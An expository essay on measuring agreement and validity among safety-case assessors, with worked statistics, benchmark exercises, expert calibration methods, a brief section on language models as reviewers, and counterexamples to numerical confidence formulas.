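Two assessors can agree on most steps of a safety argument without reading it. If each independently flags 5 per cent of the steps at random, they both flag a given step with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and both pass it with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so on average they agree on 90.5 per cent of the steps. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists this as a drawback of percentage agreement, which ignores chance and so makes agreement look better than it is.

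The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the assessors agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would have agreed if each had flagged as many items as they actually did, but at random. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. In the example, *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 0.905, so kappa is 0.

Now suppose the assessors do read the argument, which has 1,000 steps. Each flags 50, and 25 of these are the same. They agree on those 25 and on the 925 steps that neither flagged, so their agreement is 95 per cent. Kappa is only (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, which better reflects the fact that each assessor passed half of the steps the other flagged.

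Kappa also depends on how often the assessors flag steps. If each had flagged half of the steps and they had still agreed on 95 per cent, kappa would have been 0.9. Comparing kappas from arguments with very different numbers of flaws is therefore risky. If both assessors pass every step, they agree completely, but kappa is undefined because the formula gives zero divided by zero.

High overall agreement can hide low agreement on one question. For *Simulation-Based Training Tools for Cleft Lip Repair*, a review of research on surgical training, two reviewers classified 24 publications in six ways. They agreed on 126 of the 144 classifications, or 87.5 per cent. But when they classified evidence about the content of an assessment, they agreed on only 62.5 per cent of the publications, with a kappa of 0.379. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 40 per cent agreement.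 The experts who rated the reasons given for defeaters agreed less often, at 56 per cent, which was no better than chance.

### A ceiling without a floor

Low reliability puts an upper limit on validity. Statisticians divide each verdict into a stable part, which an equally good assessor using the same method would reproduce, and random error. Reliability, *r*, is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from the stable part, and the correlation between two such assessors estimates it. Since random error has no correlation with the truth,

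correlation of the verdicts with the truth = √*r* × correlation of the stable part with the truth.

The last term cannot be greater than 1, so if the reliability is 0.49, the correlation between the verdicts and the truth cannot be more than √0.49, or 0.70. With a reliability of 0.81, the maximum is 0.90.

High reliability does not guarantee any minimum level of validity, because what assessors agree on may have nothing to do with the truth. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) lists many things that influence the grades teachers give to essays, including the writer's handwriting and name. If two teachers both like neat handwriting, their grades will agree more closely but will not be a better measure of what the student knows. Similarly, two safety reviewers who judged only the neatness of the diagrams could have a reliability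 of 0.95 and a validity of zero.

Adding assessors raises the maximum possible validity of their average verdict but doesn't guarantee a minimum. The average verdict of *k* assessors has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of a single assessor. Five assessors with an individual reliability of 0.49 therefore have a joint reliability of about 0.83, which raises the maximum validity to 0.91. *Consistency of Judging Under the World Boxing 10-Point Must Scoring System* found relatively high reliability for the combined scores of five judges at the 2025 World Championships, but warned that this cannot show whether the judges share a bias. Earlier researchers could compare judges' decisions with stoppages, which don't depend on the judges' scores, and they found that the home advantage in European championship boxing was greater when the judges decided the bout.

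### Two reviewers and three safety cases

A small study of published safety cases produced some data on agreement, although that was not its purpose. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two members of their team independently read three safety cases and mark any reasoning that seemed faulty. The cases were for letting aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, managing all of Europe's airspace as one system (a preliminary case), and storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation.

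| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Total without duplicates | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aircraft separation** | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| **Whole airspace** | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| **Nuclear waste** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The total for the waste store is two because the reviewers later decided that one of A's three objections was mistaken. For aircraft separation, the reviewers agreed on only four of the 29 fallacies, or 14 per cent. These figures are not enough to calculate kappa, because the reviewers did not count the inferences that neither of them marked.

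It is tempting to use the overlap to estimate how many fallacies both reviewers missed. This is the biologists' method of counting fish, known as capture-recapture, with reviewer A's findings in place of the marked fish. Reviewer B found 18 fallacies in the aircraft separation case, and A had found four of them, or 22 per cent. If A found the same share of all the fallacies, there were

15 / (4 / 18) = 15 × 18 / 4 ≈ 68,

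and nearly 40 of them escaped both reviewers. The same calculation gives 20 for the whole-airspace case. It gives no answer for the waste store, where the reviewers had no findings in common.

The figure of 68 is unreliable, mainly because the reviewers took notes differently. Evidence in the aircraft separation case was repeatedly irrelevant to the claim it was supposed to support. For example, the argument that the design of the flight crews' training was valid had four premises, three of which were only that somebody had specified parts of the training. One faulty inference of this general type occurred 15 times. Reviewer B marked it every time, while reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few instances.

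The tallies imply that A marked four of the 15 occurrences of the repeated inference, and that these four make up the entire overlap. If A had marked all 15, A's count would have been 26, the overlap would have been 15, and the estimate would have been 26 × 18 / 15, or about 31. If both reviewers had marked the repeated inference only once, A would have had 12 findings and B four, with one in common, and the estimate would have been 48. The reviewers would have noticed the same problems in all three cases. If each distinct problem is counted once, they agreed on one out of 15.

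Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to get a fuller list of fallacies, not to measure consistency, although they called the disparity between the reviewers significant. They suggest that reviewer A may have found a greater variety of fallacies because A had more experience with logic and argumentation.

Even with better records, capture-recapture would be unreliable, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose an argument has 20 obvious flaws, each of which a reviewer finds 90 per cent of the time, and 80 subtle ones, each of which a reviewer finds 10 per cent of the time. Two reviewers will find about 26 flaws each and have about 17 in common, most of them obvious. Capture-recapture estimates the total as 26 × 26 / 17, or about 40 flaws, when there are 100. The large overlap makes the reviewers look thorough, though they have missed most of the subtle flaws. If neither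 reviewer has learned to recognise some kind of flaw, the estimate leaves out every flaw of that kind.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Researchers have measured agreement between risk analysts on a much larger scale. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised a series of exercises in which several teams analysed the same installation. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) summarises four of them, on subjects such as system reliability and human error. Later exercises covered chemical plants.

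In one of these, which ran from 1998 to 2001, seven teams analysed a plant that stores ammonia. They had the same documents, visited the site together and received the answers to one another's questions. Six of the teams estimated how many times a year certain accidents would happen. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports their estimates before and after the organisers told everyone to use the same assumptions about details such as pipe length. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest.

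| Accident | Teams' own assumptions | Common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| **Break in a 10-inch pipe** | 20,000 | 6 |
| **Failure of the arm that unloads ships** | 1,400 | 600 |
| **Failure of the arm that unloads trucks** | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| **Rupture of a truck's tank** | 150 | 3,100 |

The teams assumed lengths for the 10-inch pipe ranging from 10 to 900 metres. Some assumed it was in use all year, and another assumed 20 hours. The organisers settled on 10 metres and 8,000 hours, and the disagreement about the pipe nearly vanished, but the disagreement about the truck's tank grew.

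The highest estimate for the truck arm came from a team that had included three extra causes, such as a truck moving while still connected. General failure data did not cover these causes, so the team guessed, and its guesses made up most of the total. Lauridsen and colleagues note that the estimates would have been much closer together without this team. But its estimate may have been the most accurate, if trucks do sometimes drive off while still connected and the other teams had not allowed enough for this. Nobody compared the estimates with real failures, so the exercise could not show whether it was.

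The six teams agreed much more closely on which accidents were more likely. All of them put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely, and four put the failure of the ship arm among the most likely. Instead of estimating probabilities, the seventh team counted how many safety barriers would have to fail before each accident could happen, and it reached the opposite conclusion about both. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that counting barriers ignores how strong they are, which is a good reason to prefer the other ranking. The agreement among the six teams is a much weaker reason, because they all approached the problem in broadly the same way.

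Human error was just as difficult to assess. Boring and colleagues describe an exercise in which 15 teams analysed the work of operators at a German nuclear plant. At first, the organisers could hardly compare the results because the teams had divided the tasks into different parts. The organisers then told the teams which errors to analyse and which two methods to use, and finally gave everyone a single, precisely defined error. The results still differed considerably. Teams using THERP, a method that supplies tables of error rates, sometimes used different tables and often chose different rows of the same table.

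Boring and colleagues point out that these exercises also lacked any comparison with real performance. Barry Kirwan, a British researcher, later made that comparison for three methods of predicting human error. He gave 30 analysts, ten for each method, descriptions of 30 errors whose actual rates were almost all known from plants or simulators. On average, 72 per cent of their estimates were within a factor of ten of the actual rate, and agreement between analysts was generally good. The estimates were therefore both fairly consistent and reasonably accurate, but Kirwan needed the recorded error rates to show that they were accurate. The errors came from fairly routine work, so the result may not apply to emergencies.

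### Shared error

Assessors can agree closely because they make the same mistake. For any group of estimates,

average squared error = squared error of the group's average + spread around that average.

Suppose five reviewers estimate the chance that a pump's sensor will miss an air bubble. They say 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 per cent, but the true figure is 10. The squared error of their average is 64, and the variance of their estimates is 0.4. Disagreement therefore accounts for less than 1 per cent of their average squared error, but it is the only part anyone can measure without knowing the true figure. *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment* (Barron, Kim and colleagues, 1998) models financial forecasts in a similar way. The model uses both the spread of the forecasts and the error in the average forecast, and nobody knows that error until the company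 announces its results.

The accounting researcher Alison Ashton asked in 1985 whether agreement can stand in for accuracy. Davis and colleagues (2000) tested this in *The relation between consensus and accuracy in low-to-moderate accuracy tasks*, with auditors who estimated how often errors occur in the accounts of three industries. In manufacturing, auditors who agreed more with the others were more accurate. In natural resources this was true only of auditors with more than 12 months' experience of the industry, and in banking only of those with more than 36 months.

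The less experienced auditors apparently used the error rates they knew from manufacturing to guess those in the other industries. They agreed with one another because they had made the same poor guess. So agreement was a fairly good sign of accuracy among people who knew the industry, but was misleading among newcomers. With a new kind of technology, every safety reviewer is a newcomer, and they may all base their expectations on the same older industry.

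Experienced people can share errors too. In a field study by Ashton, executives consistently predicted figures that were too low. After a crude correction for their average error, their predictions were more accurate than those of statistical models corrected in the same way. Nobody could have made this correction by comparing the executives with one another.

When assessors make the same error, it is often because they relied on the same sources. In the study with four crews at an American training simulator, all nine teams of analysts could visit the plant and interview its training staff. Many of the teams underestimated the difficulty of the hardest task, at which all four crews failed. Liao and colleagues suggest that the teams either had not analysed closely enough how the emergency would develop or had drawn wrong conclusions from the interviews. Reviewers of a safety case also share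 sources, since they depend on documents that the maker chose. If the maker does not mention that the sensor has changed, every reviewer may accept the bubble tests.

Common training and standards have the same effect. Engineers who learned to look for hazards from the same standard list will tend to miss what the list omits. Methods can also be less independent than they look. In the German reactor exercise, THERP agreed well with another method, SLIM, partly because some teams had used THERP's figures to calibrate SLIM.

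Showing assessors the same information can make each of them more accurate but the group less accurate. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (2016) tracked what users of Estimize, a website for forecasting company earnings, looked at before they made a forecast. Those who viewed more public information made better forecasts but relied less on what they knew privately. As a result, the group's average left out useful private knowledge and became less accurate. This is a good reason for safety reviewers to write down their concerns alone before they meet, as the team that examined Google DeepMind's safety case did.

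The formula for flaws planted in the same document also shows that extra reviewers add little when their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent reviewers, and adding more reviewers can't raise that figure above two.

Running one language model many times is an extreme case. If a regulator runs the same model on a safety case 100 times and gets the same verdict 98 times, the model is consistent, but the regulator doesn't have 98 independent opinions, because a gap in the model's training affects every run. Rewording the question or using models from several companies should make the errors somewhat less alike, but models from different companies have probably learned from much of the same text.

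Shared error also distorts attempts to identify the best assessors by how often they agree with the majority. *As if sand were stone* compares this measure with raters' agreement with an external reference and finds that it overestimates their accuracy. The same problem can arise in studies that treat a panel's verdict as correct, and in statistical models that estimate accuracy from several raters' verdicts.

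### What disagreement can prove

When assessors disagree, we can work out the minimum error they must have made, even if nobody knows the right answers. If two assessors give opposite verdicts on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions, they have made at least 20 mistakes between them, so their average error rate is at least 10 per cent. The highest frequency estimate for the truck arm was 14,000 times the lowest, so at least one team was wrong by a factor of at least √14,000, or about 118.

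Disagreement between assessors can be enough to reject a method. Suppose a regulator approves pumps whose safety cases score at least 0.95 on some formula. If two competent teams apply the formula to the same safety case and one gets 0.99 while the other gets 0.60, approval depends on which team did the calculation. If this happens often, the regulator should not use the formula, and does not need to wait for a pump to fail to decide that.

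Disagreement can also expose overconfidence. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an early exercise in which the teams gave error ranges for their estimates that were significantly narrower than the differences between the teams, so at least some of those ranges must have missed the true value.

Disagreement between assessors does not necessarily make their judgments useless. The ammonia teams could not estimate frequencies reliably, but their rankings might still help an inspector decide what to check first. A low correlation between assessors can also come from the choice of safety cases, because even good assessors will struggle to rank cases that are about equally strong. When reviewers are searching for flaws, it is useful for them to find different ones. The two reviewers of the aircraft separation case found 29 fallacies between them, of which the more prolific reviewer found 18. Their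 small overlap is strong evidence against relying on one reviewer, but it does not show that either was bad at finding fallacies.

Disagreement is probably most useful for showing where a method's instructions are vague. The ammonia teams had to estimate how far a dangerous cloud would spread after the "catastrophic rupture" of the large refrigerated tank. Some took this to mean that the whole contents escaped at once. Others assumed the inner tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one team assumed 40 per cent of the roof gave way. The teams were therefore modelling different accidents, which a clearer definition would have prevented.

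Liao and colleagues found similar gaps in methods for predicting human error. Some methods included several ways to model a task but no guidance on when to use each, and some had analysts rate factors whose definitions overlapped. In the aircraft separation case, each of Greenwell's two reviewers marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, but not the same two, so a checklist item such as "look for ambiguous language" would need examples.

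If agreement improves after researchers clarify the instructions, the verdicts have not necessarily become more accurate. The estimates for the 10-inch pipe converged because the organisers told every team to assume a length of 10 metres, and they would have converged just as well if the real pipe had been 900 metres long. Similarly, if a regulator told reviewers to treat every change of sensor as minor, they would all approve the pump, even though it misses air bubbles.

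## Can expert verdicts stand in for outcomes?

Researchers who have no outcomes sometimes use expert verdicts as the criterion instead. An expert judges each argument in a set of safety arguments, or a panel discusses them until it agrees on a verdict for each. The researchers then apply the method they want to test to the same arguments and measure how closely its verdicts match the experts'. A regulator could test a formula for judging infusion pump safety cases this way within weeks, using 30 cases and three experienced reviewers. The result would show how well the formula imitates the reviewers, but how much it showed about the quality of the formula would depend on how often the reviewers were right.

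Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, looked for evidence supporting 12 numerical methods and found empirical tests of only two. One test compared a formula with people's verdicts on arguments, and the other collected people's opinions of the method.

### A formula and 31 students

Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski described the first test in *Expert assessment of arguments* (2008). In their method, a reviewer judges the separate parts of an argument and a formula combines the judgements. Cyra and Górski explain in *Support for argument structures review and assessment* (2011) that setting out an argument explicitly is meant to limit reliance on judgement to the issues where judgement deserves trust.

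The reviewer rates each premise twice. The first rating is a decision in one of four categories, from "rejectable" to "acceptable". The second is the reviewer's confidence in that decision, in one of six categories from "lack of confidence" to "for sure". The reviewer also rates the warrant, the statement of why the premises support the conclusion. Scaling functions turn these words into numbers, and the formula depends on the type of argument. If each premise covers part of the conclusion, belief in the conclusion is

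belief in the warrant × weighted average of the beliefs in the premises.

If every premise is necessary, the formula multiplies the beliefs instead of averaging them. When the warrant is certain and two equally weighted premises are believed to degrees 0.9 and 0.5, averaging gives 0.7 and multiplying gives 0.45.

Cyra and Górski ran an experiment with 31 final-year master's students in information technology. The students had a good background in logic and mathematics and attended a two-hour lecture on arguments of this kind. Cyra and Górski divided them into three groups, each with a different type of argument, and gave each student five simple arguments with the premises already rated. The students rated the conclusions and, where the argument had one, the warrant. One group also chose weights for the premises. Cyra and Górski had students rate some conclusions twice and compared the students'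 ratings with the formula's.

| Comparison | Smallest difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| **A student's first and repeated ratings** | 0.62 categories | 1.03 categories |
| **A student's rating and the formula's** | 0.66 categories | 1.10 categories |

The range in each row covers different types of argument and both kinds of rating. The differences are root-mean-square values, which the experimenters calculated by squaring each difference, averaging the squares and taking the square root. For example, a student who repeated half of the ratings exactly and changed the other half by one category would have a difference of 0.71.

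The formula therefore matched the students' ratings about as closely as the students matched themselves. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging, but their main objection is that the experimenters tested the formula on the same ratings they had used to derive its scaling functions, which tends to make a formula look more accurate than it is. The standard remedy is cross-validation, in which researchers fit the formula to part of the data, test it on the rest, and repeat this with different parts. The published papers do not mention any such precaution. The problem is probably worse here than in Burgess's parole table, because each group had only about ten students and five arguments.

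Graydon and Holloway also doubt that students judge arguments the way experienced professionals do, or that five examples can represent all arguments of a type. People may generally misjudge these examples, in which case a formula that matched their ratings would also be wrong, even if it passed cross-validation.

Even as a test of imitation, the result is weaker than it looks. Two ratings by the same student both contain random error, but a formula that captured the student's settled opinion would contain none. If the errors are independent and equally large, the difference between such a formula and a student's rating should be smaller than the difference between the student's two ratings by a factor of √2, which means between 0.44 and 0.73. The formula also needs comparing with a rule that ignores the argument and always returns the average rating. If the students had divided their ratings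 evenly between two neighbouring categories, that rule would have been off by only 0.5.

### Copying the experts' mistakes

Suppose an expert gives the right verdict on 80 of 100 safety arguments. Method A is right on 90, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the expert's. The two will agree when both are right or both are wrong, so for yes-or-no verdicts the expected match is

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74.

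Method B reproduces the expert's verdicts. It is right on 80 of the 100 arguments but matches the expert on all of them, so a study that used the expert as its criterion would rank B far above A. No method can score higher than a perfect copy of the expert in such a study, and a method that corrects one of the expert's mistakes is marked wrong for it.

This is a serious problem for numerical methods, because they are often meant to improve on unaided judgement. Graydon and Holloway found the hope of such an improvement in the papers on five of the 12 methods, including Cyra and Górski's. Cyra and Górski justified their method partly by arguing that people are bad at complex inference from uncertain sources, but in their experiment they counted agreement with people's conclusions as evidence for their formula.

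Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease shows how misleading it could be to use expert ratings as the criterion. If he had used the pathologists' overall severity ratings instead of survival times, the best formula would have been one that reproduced those ratings, even though they didn't predict survival.

Expert verdicts are more useful as a criterion when the experts have much more information than the method uses. A panel might spend a month on a pump's safety case, question the engineers and repeat the bubble tests. If a one-hour checklist usually led to the same verdict, the regulator would have a reason to use it for a first look. That agreement would support the checklist as a quicker substitute for the panel, but not as an improvement on it.

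### Asking experts whether a method is accurate

The second test that Graydon and Holloway found was a survey about a method by Nair and colleagues. In this method, an assessor answers questions about a piece of evidence, such as whether the people who compiled a list of hazards were competent, and the answers are then combined. Twenty-one safety experts watched a presentation of the method and said how strongly they agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed.

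An earlier report, *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues, 2014), describes a version of the survey with nine participants, six of whom agreed. The researchers had emailed practitioners they knew, asked them to tell colleagues, and posted the survey on LinkedIn. Participants saw slides and a demonstration video. The questionnaire followed the Technology Acceptance Model, which predicts whether people will adopt a tool from how useful and easy to use they think it is. The questionnaire was a reasonable way to study adoption, but it did not measure accuracy.

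Graydon and Holloway point out that people in surveys sometimes give the answers they think the researchers want. They also ask how the experts could have known whether the method was accurate, since its accuracy may depend on fine details, such as how well analysts choose weights, and nobody had data on these.

A mistake in the 2014 report illustrates the difference between liking a method and checking it. In the worked example, the method assigns 9.9 per cent of the belief to "Medium" confidence in the hazard list, 45.2 per cent to "High" and 28.1 per cent to "Very High", and leaves the rest as doubt. Nair and colleagues give the median of this distribution as "Medium". They appear to have taken the median of the five percentages instead of the median grade, which is "High" no matter which grade the doubt is assigned to. A participant could find the method sensible and easy to use without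 noticing this mistake.

Opinions also depend on who is asked. In the survey, 13 of 21 experts expected a numerical method to improve accuracy, while most of the practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed viewed such methods negatively. Neither group can settle the question without a record of how often the methods had been right. Practitioners are much better placed to say what stops them using a method. Those interviewed mentioned the extra work, inadequate guidance and results that were hard to interpret, and developers should take these complaints seriously.

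### Are experts better at estimating risk?

Using experts as the criterion would be less of a problem if they were nearly always right. Rae and Alexander reviewed the evidence on expert estimates of major accident risks and found no good support for the belief that these are more accurate than other people's. They cite Rowe and Wright's earlier review of eight studies comparing experts with lay people. None of the studies measured accuracy, so they showed at most that the two groups gave different estimates. In another study, insurance underwriters judged death rates only slightly better than lay people did, although they regularly saw such data at work. Experts asked for a range of values have also tended to give narrower ranges without being more accurate.

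This is mostly an absence of evidence. It does not show that experts and lay people are equally good. Rae and Alexander think experts may deserve special trust where they understand the causes well, as when an engineer calculates whether a structure will bear a load. An expert's view on whether a sensor can detect a bubble is therefore a better criterion than the same expert's view on whether the whole pump is acceptably safe.

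Rae and Alexander conclude that the average of several experts' estimates is more accurate than one expert's estimate in almost all forecasting situations. Suppose a sensor misses 8 bubbles in 1,000, and two experts estimate 2 and 12. Their errors are 6 and 4, or 5 on average, but the average of their estimates is 7, which is off by only 1. The gain comes from having estimates on both sides of the truth, so it disappears when all the experts err in the same direction.

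Rae and Alexander found no evidence that complicated ways of combining estimates bring any further gain. They cite a review that found more than 30 papers on estimating the risk of accidents at sea by combining expert opinions in Bayesian networks. These networks link many uncertain claims by conditional probabilities. Most of the papers claimed greater objectivity and less bias, but none provided evidence of greater accuracy.

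Researchers who want a single expert verdict often use a Delphi panel. Its members answer separately and anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually over several rounds. They can learn from one another this way without deferring to the most senior member. Rae and Alexander, writing about group judgement in general, say only that interaction may improve accuracy. Interaction works best when people recognise the right answer as soon as they hear it. Otherwise groups tend to move towards the majority, and the most confident member may be wrong. Panels are therefore probably better at finding a forgotten battery, which is obvious once someone mentions it, than at deciding how much confidence a whole safety case deserves.

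Rae and Alexander also argue that researchers should validate a risk analysis according to its use. If it only explains how a decision was made, accuracy is not a meaningful test, and clarity matters more. But if it helps people decide what to do about a risk, it has to describe that risk well. A regulator uses a safety case in the second way when deciding whether a pump may go on sale, so showing that experts find the case clear and reasonable would not be enough to validate it. Rae and Alexander add that when experts put a number on a very rare failure, they are in practice endorsing the design and the process behind it. A formula that matched their numbers might therefore predict only which designs experts endorse.

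### Testing the experts first

The mathematician Roger Cooke responds to these doubts by testing experts on questions whose answers analysts can check. In his classical model, experts first answer about ten or more such questions from their own field. For each question, an expert gives three values that they judge to have a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance, respectively, of being above the true answer. Analysts then score the answers in two ways.

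The calibration score checks whether the stated chances are right. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5 per cent of the true answers should fall below the lowest value, 45 per cent in each of the two middle intervals, and 5 per cent above the highest value. If the actual shares over *n* questions are *s*₁ to *s*₄, the analyst calculates

2*n* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/0.05) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/0.45) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/0.45) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/0.05)].

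The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. The analyst finds it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. If the four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the ten answers, the score is about 0.83. If they contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, the score is about 0.002, because the expert's ranges were much too narrow.

An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the method also uses an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For one question, it is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*) over the four intervals, where *p* is the probability the expert gives to an interval and *r* is the share of the whole scale that the interval covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 spreads the probability evenly and scores 0, while one who answers 40, 50 and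 60 scores about 1.15. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, usually giving no weight to badly calibrated experts, and then uses the weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions of real interest.

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) analysed 49 studies with 516 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to errors by air traffic controllers. Only 133 of the experts passed a standard test of calibration at the 5 per cent level. This alone is a good reason not to use an untested expert's verdict as a criterion.

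The experts also differed by more than chance. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts whose performance differed only by chance. If the real experts had been interchangeable, the panel's average calibration score should have been above the middle of the shuffled results in about half of the 49 studies. It was above the middle in 42.

Cooke and colleagues tested the weights by cross-validation, a step missing from the papers on the student experiment. They set the weights with 80 per cent of the test questions and scored the panel on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. In 42 of the 49 studies, the weighted panel had a better combined score than an equally weighted one. The improvement came from narrower ranges, since the weighted panel's average calibration score was slightly worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal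 weights. A regulator who mainly fears overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

The weights for a single panel can also be unstable. In a study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 questions, and eight of them received some weight in at least one of the 560 splits of the questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from none to all of the total, depending on which questions the analysts used. Cooke and colleagues therefore say that the results validate the weighting procedure but not any particular set of weights.

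### From test questions to safety arguments

Researchers dispute whether skill on the test questions carries over to the real ones. Rae and Alexander recount an exchange in which Bolger and Rowe argued that the test mainly rewards skill at expressing uncertainty as probabilities. Someone who knows little but is modest about it could outscore an overconfident expert. Cooke replied that the weights are meant to reflect calibration, and that there is no reason to think calibration would fail to carry over. The cross-validation cannot settle the dispute, because it only shows that skill carries over from some test questions to others of the same kind.

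Parts of a safety case are quite close to such test questions. Reviewers could estimate how many bubbles per 1,000 a sensor will miss, or how many of 100 nurses will enter a wrong dose, and the regulator could then measure the actual numbers. Reviewers who did well would deserve more trust on similar claims. But estimating a quantity is a different task from noticing that the maker tested the wrong sensor or forgot the battery, and a reviewer might be excellent at one and poor at the other.

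A regulator could investigate this by having the same reviewers first estimate measurable quantities, then review safety cases with planted flaws and clean copies. If the best-calibrated reviewers also had the highest d′, it would make sense to weight a panel by calibration. If not, the planted flaws would be better test questions for choosing reviewers. Either way, the weights would be based on known answers instead of reputation, which is the main advantage of Cooke's approach.

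### Language models as reviewers

Researchers who test language models as reviewers of safety cases also need a criterion. *LLMs as Judges* had four models review four published assurance cases, including one for a pump that delivers painkillers. Each model reviewed each case five times for every combination of four review criteria and three wordings of the instructions, which gave 960 reviews. The researchers had no answer key and did not compare the models with human reviewers. Two of them rated a sample of the reviews to agree on guidelines, and one then rated all 960 for how informative, coherent and useful they were.

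These ratings are one knowledgeable reader's opinion of the reviews, and invented facts made them worse. They don't measure what share of the flaws the models found. When more detailed instructions also told the models to describe each problem and suggest a remedy, the ratings for informativeness improved greatly. On one criterion, GPT-4.1's average went from 3.6 to 1.25, where 1 is the best score. The models may have reasoned better, or the format may have made their reviews look more complete. The models hardly agreed on how good the assurance cases were.

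The researchers did know about a few faults. Two of the assurance cases used the same label for different elements, and one contained claims with no support. Counting how often each model reported these faults would have given a hit rate, though only for simple structural errors. The four models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind current ones, but testing newer models the same way would leave the same gap.

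Graydon and Lehman at NASA examined the wider literature because of what they called "buzz" about AI in certification, such as a Federal Aviation Administration document suggesting that AI could generate the supporting paperwork. Some of the studies compared a model's output with what people had written, so a model could lose marks for finding a real flaw that those people had missed.

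## What do counterexamples show about methods for calculating confidence?

Some safety arguments are so bad that nobody needs an accident record or a panel of experts to see it. Researchers can write such an argument, apply an assessment method to it and check whether the method rejects it. Suppose an infusion pump has 21 hazards. The maker has fully controlled 20 of them but has done nothing about the last, which is that the pump can empty its whole syringe into the patient at once. A formula that averages confidence over the hazards gives

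(20 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 21 ≈ 0.95.

A regulator who approved every pump with a score of at least 0.95 would approve this one. This is a counterexample, a case in which a method gives a clearly wrong answer.

### Twelve techniques from 15 papers

In their 2016 study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway looked for counterexamples to all 12 numerical techniques they had found in 15 papers. Five of the techniques use Bayesian networks, and one uses weighted averages. The other six use Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory, such as the Subjective Logic used in the traffic-cone calculation.

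Apart from one experiment with students and one survey, the papers mostly supported their techniques with a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Such an example is weak evidence that a technique will work on other arguments, but a single implausible answer is enough to show that it can't be trusted in every case.

Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each published example, then changed it, keeping the original weights and rules where possible to make it harder to accuse them of misusing the technique. Reproducing the examples was often difficult. For one technique, they had to find missing inputs by trial and error. For another, the equations contained misprints, and they had to work out the correct equations from the results. Two papers had no worked example they could reproduce, and the claims in a third paper's example were too unclear to vary sensibly. They found counterexamples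 for the other nine techniques.

### Good evidence that hides bad evidence

The most common fault, found in six techniques, was that strong evidence about some hazards hid missing or contrary evidence about others. In a technique by Ayoub and colleagues, an analyst gives each piece of evidence ratings for sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty that add up to one. The technique averages these ratings across separate hazards.

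Graydon and Holloway extended the original example to 21 hazards. Twenty had a sufficiency of 0.8, based on formal verification, and one had 0.815, based on a fault tree analysis and tests. The average was 0.801. They then supposed that somebody had entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one hazard, so that the proof did not show what it was meant to show. They lowered the sufficiency for that hazard to 0.05, but the overall figure hardly changed:

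(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 ≈ 0.765.

Ayoub and colleagues had rejected one argument because its uncertainty was very high relative to its sufficiency. Here the uncertainty was only 0.096, so the argument was acceptable by that standard. In another variant, all the proofs were sound, but operating records showed one hazard occurring far more often than the limit allowed. The overall sufficiency was still 0.777.

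Graydon and Holloway do not consider this fault necessarily fatal, but they worry that engineers would use a high score as a reason not to investigate a failed test. It is also hard to say exactly when a score is wrong, because few of the papers specify how high it must be before a system goes into service.

### The same hazards, divided differently

Engineers can list the overheating of a pump's battery and motor as one hazard or two. If the design and the evidence stay the same, this choice should make little difference to anyone's confidence, but it substantially changed the confidence calculated with three techniques.

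One method, Yamamoto's weighted average, rates claims from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied). Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with ten equally weighted hazards. They rated nine of them 2 and the tenth −1, because the only evidence about the tenth was the responsible engineer's opinion that it probably was not controlled. The top claim depended equally on these hazards and on a claim, rated 2, that the list of hazards was complete.

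| | Average for the hazards | Top claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten separate hazards** | (9 × 2 − 1) / 10 = 1.7 | (1.7 + 2) / 2 = 1.85 |
| **First nine merged into one** | (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5 | (0.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.25 |

To the nearest whole number, merging the hazards changes the verdict from "strongly satisfied" to "satisfied", although the system is the same.

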